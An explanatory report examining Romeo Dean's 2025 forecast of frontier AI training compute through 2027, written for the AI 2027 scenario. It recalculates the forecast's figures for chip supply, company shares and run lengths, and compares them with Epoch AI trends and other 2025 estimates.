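# Romeo Dean's forecast of frontier training-run compute through 2027

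## How training runs are measured, and how fast they had grown by early 2025

Training runs are measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025) projects that the largest AI training run will reach about 2e28 FLOP (a 2 followed by 28 zeros) by early 2027, roughly 1,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, until its systems surpass humans at every task. He wrote the scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and the blogger Scott Alexander. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Their story for 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in compute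 (computing power), algorithms and benchmark scores, so it depends heavily on how large training runs can get and how soon.

### From chips to FLOP

A training run is the computation that produces a model. It consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, so the number of multiplications and additions, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a fair measure of its size. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of computation.

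Most of the public figures on training runs come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of them. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a formula for working out a run's size from its hardware:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × seconds × utilization**

Dean measures the speed term against Nvidia's H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024, which performs about 1e15 FLOP/s. He converts other chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by processing speed. Nvidia's B200, at 2.5e15 FLOP/s, counts as 2.5 H100e, and he expected its successor, the R200, to count as 6. The unit suits training but is a rougher guide to running a finished model, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic, and Dean switches to a unit of memory bandwidth for part of that analysis.

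Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because some of the work does not divide evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives a typical range of 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43 percent with 8,192 H100s and 38 percent with 16,384. Dean assumes 30 to 40 percent, which is within the typical range.

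He applies the formula to OpenAI's position in 2024, supposing that the company ran 100,000 H100s for four months, or about 1.05e7 seconds. At 30 percent utilization:

**100,000 × 1e15 × 1.05e7 × 0.30 ≈ 3e26 FLOP**

At 40 percent utilization the result would be about 4e26 FLOP, so a plausible disagreement over utilization alone changes it by a third. By the same arithmetic, a 2e28 FLOP training run would take about 2.1 million H100e working on one model for a full year at 30 percent utilization.

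When a developer discloses a model's architecture and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly, because this avoids guessing the utilization. The rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Two of the six are used to compute the model's output and four to work out how to correct it. The two methods give similar results for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Epoch AI's count of operations is 3.8e25 FLOP, and the hardware formula gives 4.0e25 with 16,000 H100s, the 72 days that Epoch AI gives for the run and 40 percent utilization. The formula is therefore accurate enough for a well-documented run, but for most frontier models outsiders have to guess the inputs.

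Precision, the number of bits used to store each number, can also skew a comparison by a factor of two. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers (FP8) as on 16-bit numbers (FP16), so the same chips running for the same time can produce different FLOP counts. Dean states his forecast in 16-bit operations and gives the 8-bit equivalent of the early-2027 run as 4e28 FLOP. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for precision, so if a developer trains that run in 8-bit, Epoch's entry should be compared with Dean's 4e28 figure.

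Dean also counts pre-training and post-training as one run. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer shapes its skills and conduct, mainly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models had used 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with them ways to use far more compute in post-training. Dean expected post-training to take most of the training compute by 2026. He also assumed that it would use the hardware less efficiently, at 20 percent utilization against 35 percent for pre-training. That seems reasonable, since in reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts at a task, and generating text tends to be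 limited by memory speed.

### GPT-4 as the yardstick

The "1,000 times GPT-4" in the forecast is 2e28 divided by 2e25, an outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Epoch AI's database lists 2.1e25, which its researchers estimated from secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration as 90 to 100 days. About 8,500 H100s could match GPT-4's estimated training compute in 95 days at 30 percent utilization.

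Epoch AI cites GPT-4's training compute as an example of its "Speculative" class of estimates, for which the nominal 90 percent interval extends 31-fold in each direction. The real error is probably much smaller. GPT-3, the predecessor from May 2020, took 3e23 FLOP, and growth of four to five times a year from there gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release. This is weak support, though, because GPT-4 is one of the models used to estimate the growth rate.

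An error in the GPT-4 estimate would change the ratio but not the forecast in FLOP, because Dean derives the 2e28 figure from chip estimates. If GPT-4 took 4e25 FLOP, the projected run would be 500 times its size but just as hard to carry out. AI 2027 also uses the multiple loosely. Its passage on late 2025 describes a planned run of 1e28 FLOP as a thousand times GPT-4, but by the scenario's own figure for GPT-4 that run is 500 times as large, and only the supplement's 2e28 is a thousand times as large.

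### Four to five times a year

Epoch AI published its main study of the historical trend in 2024, with data up to May of that year. Epoch AI fitted growth rates to several overlapping groups of models:

| Models in the sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
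| Ten largest, after a slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | Aug 2017 to May 2024 | 5x | 3x to 10x |

Its researchers summarized this growth as four to five times a year and recommended that range as a baseline for the future, before accounting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. They acknowledged how much the finer results depend on their choices. For instance, the 4.2x figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, which used enormous amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. The researchers also could not rule out that growth had been accelerating.

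The current estimate of the trend is slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch's summary of its findings gives a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x.

This figure is based on language models whose training compute was among the five largest at the time of their release. The growth rate is the slope of a line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale. One version of the analysis, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, used 42 models. A line through the record holders alone would rest on far fewer points, so one bad estimate or unusual run could tilt it. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the single largest model to the top 20 and found the growth rates fairly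 stable. The cutoff affects the estimated level of compute more than its growth rate. A line through the top five lies below the largest model of the day, which is what Dean's forecast concerns.

The largest known training run by early 2025 was for Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26 FLOP, and Epoch's list of the largest models puts it at 4.6e26. That is 22 times the compute used for GPT-4, which came out 23 months earlier, so growth was almost exactly 5x a year. However, Grok-3 was far ahead of other models. The same list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, a figure inferred from benchmark scores using a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

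Where did the growth come from? Epoch AI split it into three parts, using the ten largest models at each date since 2018:

- The number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year.
- The length of runs grew 1.53x a year.
- The speed of each chip grew 1.41x a year.

Multiplied together, these give 3.6x, somewhat less than the 4.2x the researchers measured directly. The product is lower because many models lack data on one of the three; for models with all three on record, it is 4.3x. Better utilization added perhaps 1.1x a year, but the researchers left it out because only 22 models had figures for it. On a logarithmic scale, additional chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes most of the increase since 2010 to larger machines, the biggest of which held over 100,000 chips by 2025.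 Growth from longer runs is the one contribution that obviously has to end, because developers cannot keep lengthening runs while better methods appear.

Dean's number looks high but not outlandish against this record. A thousandfold increase between March 2023 and March 2027 requires growth of 5.6x a year. Growing at 5x a year from 2e25, the frontier would reach 1.3e28 by March 2027. At 4x and 6x, the ends of Epoch's interval, it would reach 5e27 and 2.6e28.

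### Could it continue to 2030?

A trend can describe the past well and still be about to hit a wall. In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could go on growing at about 4x a year until the end of the decade. Its researchers concluded that runs of around 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4 and the same size of jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They examined four possible constraints and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

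| Constraint | Supply or limit by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Minimum time per training step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The latency limit exists because training proceeds in steps, and each step has to wait for the previous one to finish. Adding chips lets a developer process more data within a step, but beyond a certain point this brings little benefit, and larger models need more steps. As the table shows, the latency limit was far off. The researchers expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chip manufacturing.

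Their power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. They expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which would spread the work out. Together these changes would limit the increase in power to about 200-fold, for a total of about 6 gigawatts. They projected that AI data centers in the US would have about 30 gigawatts. If the best-placed company held a third of that and devoted 80 percent of its share to one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, more than the run would need.

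That calculation assumes 8-bit training, so the comparable figure for Dean's early-2027 run is 4e28, a fifth of what Epoch considered feasible by 2030. Epoch also addressed a narrower question than Dean did, estimating what developers would be physically able to do but leaving open whether any of them would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

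## The April 2025 forecast, step by step

Dean starts from all the AI chips in the world and narrows them down to those working on one model:

**world stock of chips × one company's share × part spent on training × time × utilization**

Dean bases his figures for the world stock largely on chipmakers' reports and plans. He has less evidence for the later steps, and his estimate of the share spent on training is mostly a guess.

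### World supply

He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. This was because each year chips would become 1.35x as fast for a given area of silicon, and factories would produce 1.65x as much silicon for AI.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
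| AI chips made, as H100-sized chips | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| AI chips made, in H100e | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock at year's end, in H100e | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Spending on AI data centers | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Power for AI data centers | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

Factories would make 60 million of the 100 million H100e in 2027. The early-2027 training run doesn't depend on those chips, because it draws on an average world stock of 38 million H100e between April 2026 and March 2027.

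The 1.35x is Epoch AI's historical trend for chip efficiency, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. He expected the R200 to be the standard chip of 2027, with six times the speed of the H100. But the R200 would also contain 2.4 times as much silicon, and production limits apply to silicon, so only the remaining 2.5x counts as efficiency. Over three years, that is about 1.35x a year. The match is a little looser than it looks, because the three factors he gives for the step from the B200 to the R200 (a larger chip, a better manufacturing process and some minor improvements) multiply to 2.2x, while he uses 2.4x for that step.

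For production, the scarcest inputs he found were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. Wafers, the silicon discs that chipmakers cut into chips, were plentiful. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3 percent of the capacity of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. He expected wafers to become a constraint only after 2027, when growth in production would slow to about 1.25x a year.

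Suppliers had expanded both about 2.5x in 2024 but expected growth of only about 1.6x a year from then on. Dean thought they would double their capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, with lower yields and taller memory stacks, and arrived at 1.65x. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so his figure is close to what the suppliers expected, which makes it one of the safer numbers in the forecast.

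The scenario affects the supply estimate in one place. Dean assumes that AI systems help design specialized chips in 2027, which raises average efficiency that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100. This adds about 5 million H100e, too late to matter much for the early-2027 run.

### One company's share

OpenAI rented an average of about 250,000 H100s during 2024, judging by reports of its costs, and Dean guessed that it had 460,000 by the end of the year. That was about 5 percent of the world's stock. He expected the leading AI company to use 15 to 20 percent by the end of 2027, or 15 to 20 million H100e. Its share would grow about 1.5x a year on top of the 2.25x growth in world supply, so its compute would grow 3.4x a year. (In the part of the supplement on training runs, the share grows only 1.4x a year, which would make the total about 3.2x.)

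Dean used OpenAI as his example of a leading company, but he thought the figures could describe any of the top one to three companies. He marked the assumption of a single leader as especially uncertain.

At first the company would rent nearly all its chips. To estimate who would own them, Dean took the big American buyers' announced spending plans for 2025 and estimated the share that would go to AI servers. He assumed that Microsoft would spend 70 percent of its announced $80 billion on them, up from 55 percent the year before, and that this $56 billion would buy 2.4 million H100e. His estimates for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI add up to 9.7 million H100e, out of world production of 11 million. That would leave 1.3 million for Oracle, China and everyone else, fewer than the 1.75 million they got in 2024 by the same method. Either production had to be higher than he forecast or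 some of his purchase estimates were too optimistic.

From late 2026 the company would also build its own data centers, spending about $90 billion to acquire 6 percent of the world's AI compute. Smaller users' shares would shrink, with the rest of the United States, for example, falling from 23 to 11 percent.

Dean projected that the leading company's revenue would rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Its annual compute costs would rise from $6 billion to $100 billion over the same period. The supplement has two versions of these costs, which give $40 billion and $30 billion for 2026. By December 2027 the company would need about 10 GW of power, a sixth of what AI would use worldwide.

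### The part spent on training

Dean estimated that OpenAI spent 40 percent of its compute on training runs in 2024, and expected the share to stay there through 2026:

| Share of the company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
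| Running AI research assistants | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

His evidence for 2024 doesn't add up to 40 percent. He considered that share consistent with one pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on 100,000 for two and a half months. Together those jobs take 650,000 chip-months, which is only 22 percent of the 3 million that a fleet averaging 250,000 chips supplies in a year. OpenAI presumably trained smaller models too, which would close some of the gap but wouldn't increase the size of the largest run. If the early-2027 run also used 22 percent, it would be about 1e28 FLOP instead of 2e28.

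The fall in 2027 follows from the scenario, in which AI systems by then do much of the company's research and need chips to test their ideas. Research experiments therefore grow from 6 percent of compute to 35 percent. Training compute grows only from about 2 million H100e in the first quarter to 3 million in the last, while the fleet doubles. Dean also cites security as a reason not to spread training over more chips, since the company would have to copy the model's weights (its learned parameters) to more places.

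### The five runs

Multiplying these factors together gives the forecast's table of training runs. AI 2027's fictional models, Agent-0 to Agent-4, provide the names:

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Training share | Forecast (FLOP) | Recalculated (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 1e27 | 1.3e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4e27 | 3.6e27 |
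| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 2e28 | 1.7e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 to Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | +1e28 | +9e27 |
| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 to Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | +1e28 | +9e27 |

The last column is a check on the table and not part of Dean's supplement. It assumes 30 percent utilization throughout and counts each period from the middle of its first month to the middle of its last. For Agent-2, whose 36 percent is roughly an average of the training shares for 2026 and early 2027, the calculation is:

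**38 million × 14% × 36% ≈ 1.9 million H100e**

**1.9 million × 1e15 FLOP/s × 2.9e7 seconds × 0.30 ≈ 1.7e28 FLOP**

That many H100e equals about 770,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. They would draw about 1.3 GW at the 700 watts per H100e that Dean assumes for 2026.

The recalculated figures are within 20 percent of the forecast for every model except Agent-0, which comes out a third too high. So Dean probably used a figure close to 30 percent, which is also the figure in his table of compute budgets. Elsewhere in the supplement, a chart of the company's total compute assumes 40 percent. At that rate, Agent-2 would reach 2.2e28, slightly closer to the forecast, but Agent-0 would reach 1.8e27, nearly double its forecast.

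His separate utilization figures, 35 percent for pre-training and 20 percent for post-training, give a lower estimate. He expected post-training to take 60 percent of training compute in 2026. If that is a share of chip time, average utilization is 26 percent and Agent-2 comes to 1.4e28. In 2027, when nearly all training is post-training, the average drops to about 21 percent, and Agent-3 and Agent-4 add about 6e27 each. His inputs therefore support estimates from about 1.4e28 to 2.2e28 for the early-2027 run, and the published 2e28 is towards the top of that range.

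### What counts as a run

A "training run" in this table is a share of all a company's chips over several months, and need not be a single job on one cluster. In the first row, Agent-0 starts training in October 2024 and needs 240,000 H100s. Dean believed that OpenAI had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s that year and that the links between its data centers were probably too weak for a larger pre-training run. But he expected developers to find ways to spread their largest runs over two or three data centers.

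The table also combines pre-training with post-training, which makes comparisons with older models awkward. Dean allots 40 percent of 2026 training compute to pre-training. For Agent-2, 40 percent of the recalculated 1.7e28 FLOP is just under 7e27. His compute budget for the calendar year gives almost the same answer, since 40 percent of 4e28 FLOP goes to training and 40 percent of that to pre-training, or 6.4e27. The pre-training part of the run would therefore use about 6e27 to 7e27 FLOP, 300 to 350 times as much as GPT-4. This is arguably the fairer comparison for judging the size of the underlying model, because pre-training took nearly all the compute when GPT-4 was trained.

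Dean guessed that Agent-2 would have about 10 trillion active parameters. He started from an estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and multiplied by the square root of 1,000. That gives 6.3 trillion, which he rounded up generously. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the pre-training compute would be enough to train a model that size on about 110 trillion tokens.

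Dean leaves the compute used to make synthetic training data out of his training total, even though the data exists only to train models. In 2026 this would take 20 percent of the company's compute, or 8e27 FLOP, and counting it as training would raise that year's total by half.

In 2027 the company keeps training the 2026 model, almost entirely with reinforcement learning, instead of starting another large pre-training run, so the table lists the compute for Agent-3 and Agent-4 as additions. If each model includes the training of the one before, Agent-3 totals about 3e28 FLOP and Agent-4 about 4e28. AI 2027 follows the same pattern, with Agent-4 starting as a copy of Agent-3.

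The dates are somewhat arbitrary for the same reason. In the scenario, Agent-2 never really finishes training, and the company updates its weights every day. In the discussion of AI 2027 on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that models in late 2026 would reach at most 1e28 FLOP. Dean agreed, and replied that his chart had an early version of Agent-2 at 1e28 by then. This fits his other figures, since 1.6 million H100e at 30 percent utilization would perform 1.1e28 operations from mid-April to the end of December. The forecast for the end of 2026 is about half the headline number, and the rest has to come in the first quarter of 2027.

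Real models raise the same difficulty. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, treats GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as probable continuations of one base model, so an outsider has to decide whether to count them as three training runs or one.

The scenario's passage on late 2025, which describes a planned run of 1e28 FLOP, uses another definition. According to a footnote in AI 2027, OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100e by then, on campuses across the country linked by fibre-optic cables, and could train such a model in 150 days. That works out at 30 percent utilization only if every chip in the network works on the run, whereas the supplement assumes that 40 percent of them do. The network is also larger than in the supplement: 2.5 million H100e is 14 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but the company's share in the run table is 9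 percent.

### Confidence labels

Dean gave each part of the supplement a status label. He called the estimates of supply and of each company's share "uncertain but informed", and the estimates of how a company divides its compute "a best guess not an informed forecast". He also labelled the training-run estimates "uncertain but informed", which seems too generous, since every row of the table includes the training share he had just called a guess. His summary is more careful and describes the training-run results as far more dependent on the scenario than the supply figures.

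Dean gave single numbers for the training runs, without ranges or probabilities. AI 2027 offers only a rough guide to the uncertainty. It describes its story up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI systems start to speed up AI research. Most of Agent-2's training period falls before the end of 2026. The further 2e28 FLOP falls entirely after it and depends on how a company would divide its chips between training and running AI systems as researchers, which had no precedent in 2025.

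## How the forecast compared with other estimates in 2025

Dean's published figures imply that training-run compute would grow about 5x a year until early 2027. Agent-0 finishes in May 2025 at 1e27 FLOP, and Agent-2 finishes 22 months later at 2e28. Part of that growth comes from rounding. At 30 percent utilization, his inputs give 1.3e27 and 1.7e28, an increase of just under 13x, or 4x a year.

| Interval | Months | Growth per year, published | Growth per year, recalculated |
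|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 to Agent-1 | 9 | 6.3x | 3.8x |
| Agent-1 to Agent-2 | 13 | 4.4x | 4.1x |
| Agent-2 to Agent-4 | 9 | 2.5x | 2.7x |

Growth slows in 2027 because the company keeps adding to its 2026 model and moves most of its new chips to other work.

Extending Epoch AI's historical trend of 5x a year, and the 4x and 6x at the ends of its interval, from GPT-4's release gives:

| | March 2027 | December 2027 |
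|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 5e27 | 1.4e28 |
| 5x a year | 1.25e28 | 4e28 |
| 6x a year | 2.6e28 | 1e29 |
| Dean's forecast | 2e28 | 4e28 |

The forecast is somewhat above the 5x line in early 2027 and back on it by the end of the year. Most of the gap was there from the start. In May 2025 the 5x line stood at 6.5e26 FLOP, and Agent-0 was already 1.5 times that. Agent-2 is 1.6 times the line. The forecast's assumption about future growth was therefore less bold than its assumption that some company was about to finish a 1e27 FLOP run in the spring of 2025, when the largest known run, Grok-3's, was less than half that size.

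Two adjustments bring the forecast closer to the trend or below it. The first is to measure growth between the ends of training runs, since Dean dates models by when training ends, while Epoch dates them by release. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but Dean says OpenAI trained it in mid-2022. Counting from then, a thousandfold increase by March 2027 is about 4.5x a year. The second adjustment is to count only pre-training, in which case Agent-2's 6e27 to 7e27 FLOP implies growth of about 4.2x a year from GPT-4's release.

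### Longer runs

In the forecast, the compute used in the company's training runs grows faster than its computing capacity, which grows 3.4x a year, because the runs get longer. Agent-0 trains for about seven months and Agent-2 for eleven, or nearly twelve if both end months count in full. Over the 22 months between their finishing dates, the hardware assigned to a run grows 3.1x a year, from 240,000 to 1.9 million H100e, and the length of a run grows 1.3x a year, so the compute used grows 4x a year.

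Dean expected more of the growth in training compute to come from hardware, and less from longer runs, than it had in the past. In Epoch AI's figures since 2018, growth in the number of chips and in their speed multiplies to 2.4x a year, and run length grew 1.53x a year.

Eleven months is longer than the limit of about nine months that Emberson and Edelman (2025) estimated for worthwhile training runs in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*. They examined 38 frontier language models for Epoch AI and found that run length had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. They estimated that this trend would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

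The limit comes from a model by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early leaves more time to train, but starting late buys better chips and allows better algorithms. If chips and algorithms improve exponentially, the best length is one divided by their combined growth rate. Epoch's updated inputs are 1.35x a year for chips (a continuous rate of 0.30) and 3x a year for algorithms (a rate of 1.10):

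**1 / (0.30 + 1.10) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months**

The result is sensitive to the inputs. With the slower algorithmic progress assumed in 2022, the same formula gave a maximum training time of 1.2 years. When better chips were the only reason to wait, it gave 3.6 years. Epoch's interval for the updated figure is 6.1 to 14.2 months, which includes Agent-2's training time.

Exceeding the ideal length also loses little effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithm quality). By the same formula, an eleven-month run would achieve about 97 percent of the effective compute of an ideal-length run with the same budget and deadline. The nine-month figure is therefore a weak argument against the forecast.

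Past practice is a better argument for a shorter run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely exceed six months. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written by a participant in a 2023 mentorship program with Epoch, tested the theory on a set of past runs and found that developers didn't behave as it assumes. They trained on chips that were on average two and a half years old, and members of the open research group EleutherAI said that people hardly considered waiting for better hardware. The author rejected the theory's account of how developers decide but found its upper limits plausible, because the longest run in the data lasted six months. If Agent-2 trained on the same chips for six months instead of eleven, it would use about 9e27 FLOP.

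The best defence of Dean's eleven-month run is that it need not be a single uninterrupted job. A developer can change its methods between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and can add chips along the way, which Epoch thought feasible with some engineering effort. Agent-2 is probably achievable this way, but it would be a different kind of run from those behind the historical trend.

### When the chips would arrive

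Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argued in a comment there that models would reach at most 1e28 FLOP in late 2026. He based the estimate on when Nvidia's chips would become available. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, was only starting to arrive in volume in spring 2025, and he expected Rubin, which includes the R200, a year and a half to two years later. That meant the first training runs on Rubin would start in late 2026 at the earliest, and much more likely in 2027, so the largest systems would have to use Blackwell until then.

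He expected the data center in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026 and to draw about 1 GW. Reaching his ceiling of 1e28 16-bit operations would take twice that much hardware. For late 2027, he thought anything above a range of 1e28 to 4e28 was very unlikely. The top of that range would require 4 GW of Rubin chips soon after their launch.

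Nesov also doubted that Rubin would be as big a step as Nvidia's announcements suggested. Nvidia advertised 3.3 times the 8-bit speed of Blackwell per rack (a cabinet of linked chips). Nesov expected only about 2 times the 16-bit speed, from 1.4 times as many transistors and perhaps 1.4 times the clock speed. Rubin Ultra, due about a year later, would have twice as many processors per chip and twice as many chips per rack, which gave buyers a reason to hold back from buying Rubin. He concluded that the forecast matched his highest estimates at some points, but that the company would spend several months around the end of 2026 with less compute than Dean's chart showed, while it waited for Rubin data centers.

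Dean, who replied under the username romeo, agreed with nearly everything. His estimate of the gain from Blackwell to Rubin was also about 2x after adjusting for the larger chip, and his chart showed Rubin coming into use in early 2027. He had written the forecast before he knew about Rubin Ultra, which he accepted was a reason to pace the buildout. But he added that by then the scenario's rapid progress begins to affect the numbers by creating urgent demand for chips to run experiments and automated researchers.

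Dean and Nesov agreed so easily partly because they had similar hardware in mind. Nesov's post *Slowdown After 2028*, also from 2025, estimates about 4e27 FLOP for a model pre-trained at Abilene, assuming a run of three and a half months at 40 percent utilization. On the same assumptions, Agent-2's 1.9 million H100e would produce about 7e27. The forecast for Agent-2 is higher, at 2e28, mostly because it assumes a longer run. In another comment, Dean made a similar estimate for a short run, calculating that 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, which contain two B200 chips each, would train a 2e27 model in four months. That is half the forecast for Agent-1, which trains for about seven months on somewhat more hardware.

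### Who would pay

After the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5, a commenter on AI 2027 also questioned whether investors would put up $100 billion for a run 100 times larger. He offered to bet that no such run would happen until at least 2027, and expected companies to spend the next two or three years on fine-tuning and products instead.

A reply in the discussion distinguished the cost of a run from the cost of the data center. A site with 100,000 H100s costs about $5 billion to build, but a three-month run uses only about $500 million of its time, and the chips can do other work for the rest of the year. For Agent-2, Dean's two versions of the company's 2026 compute costs come to $7,500 to $10,000 per H100e per year, so the run itself would cost roughly $13 billion to $18 billion.

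Investors would have to pay for the sites, though. According to the same reply, OpenAI had already raised the $25 billion to $30 billion needed for Abilene, which would supply more than half of the hardware for Agent-2. A Rubin site able to train a 5e28 model in 2027 would cost about $150 billion. That estimate was based on the assumptions that revenue would triple every year and that investment would rise in proportion. Another reader called the second assumption a leap of faith. Doubts about funding are therefore a more serious problem for the late-2027 figures than for the 2e28 run.

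*Slowdown After 2028* puts the financial limit a little later. Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55x a year, from about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for GPT-4 to the Blackwell chips at Abilene. The cost of these systems was rising 2.35x a year, so a 2028 system would cost $140 billion and could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Growth would then fall to 1.4x a year, the rate at which chips get cheaper for a given speed. A commenter multiplied the same growth factors that Dean's supplement uses and got about 3.4x a year, which closely matches Nesov's rate. The agreement is useful because Nesov worked from spending and Dean from chip production.

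Dean responded to doubts about revenue by writing that AI 2027 is "not a median forecast but a modal forecast", a plausible story on the faster side of what the team expected. If AI agents became as capable as they do in the scenario, he thought $140 billion of revenue in 2027 might be conservative. He didn't defend that figure as a median forecast without that condition. This is a fair defence of the scenario, but it leaves the compute figures for late 2027 with little independent support.

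### What a government could do

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI in July, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the United States could manage a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the country's AI chips. They assumed a 100-day run on 27 million H100e and spending of $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. They weren't predicting that such a project would happen.

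The estimate for the government's run counts 8-bit operations, so the equivalent in Dean's units is about 1e29, or 2.5 times his total for Agent-4. The gap in hardware is smaller, because Dean expected the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100e by then but to use only a fifth of them for training. If that company used all of them for training for 100 days, it could reach about half the compute of the government's run.

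The estimates differ more on supply. Berg and Ho got their 27 million by extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American buyers, while Dean expected companies in the United States to own 87 million H100e by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho left out Google's chips, which accounts for some of the gap, and different price assumptions account for more. They assumed that an H100e would start at about $45,000 and that its price would fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, to about $27,000 in the third year. Dean assumed $15,000 for 2027. He also expected far more spending. If Berg and Ho were closer on supply, the leading company in Dean's forecast would need a much larger share of the world's chips to reach his totals.

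They may have been optimistic about power. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, which gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. At the 550 watts per H100e that Dean assumes for that year, the project would need about 15 GW. They also warned that such a jump in scale requires trial runs, which take time no matter how many chips a developer has. This warning also applies to Dean's forecast.

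### How many large models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed the compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. Their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets, count all models released by the end of each year:

| Training compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1e26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
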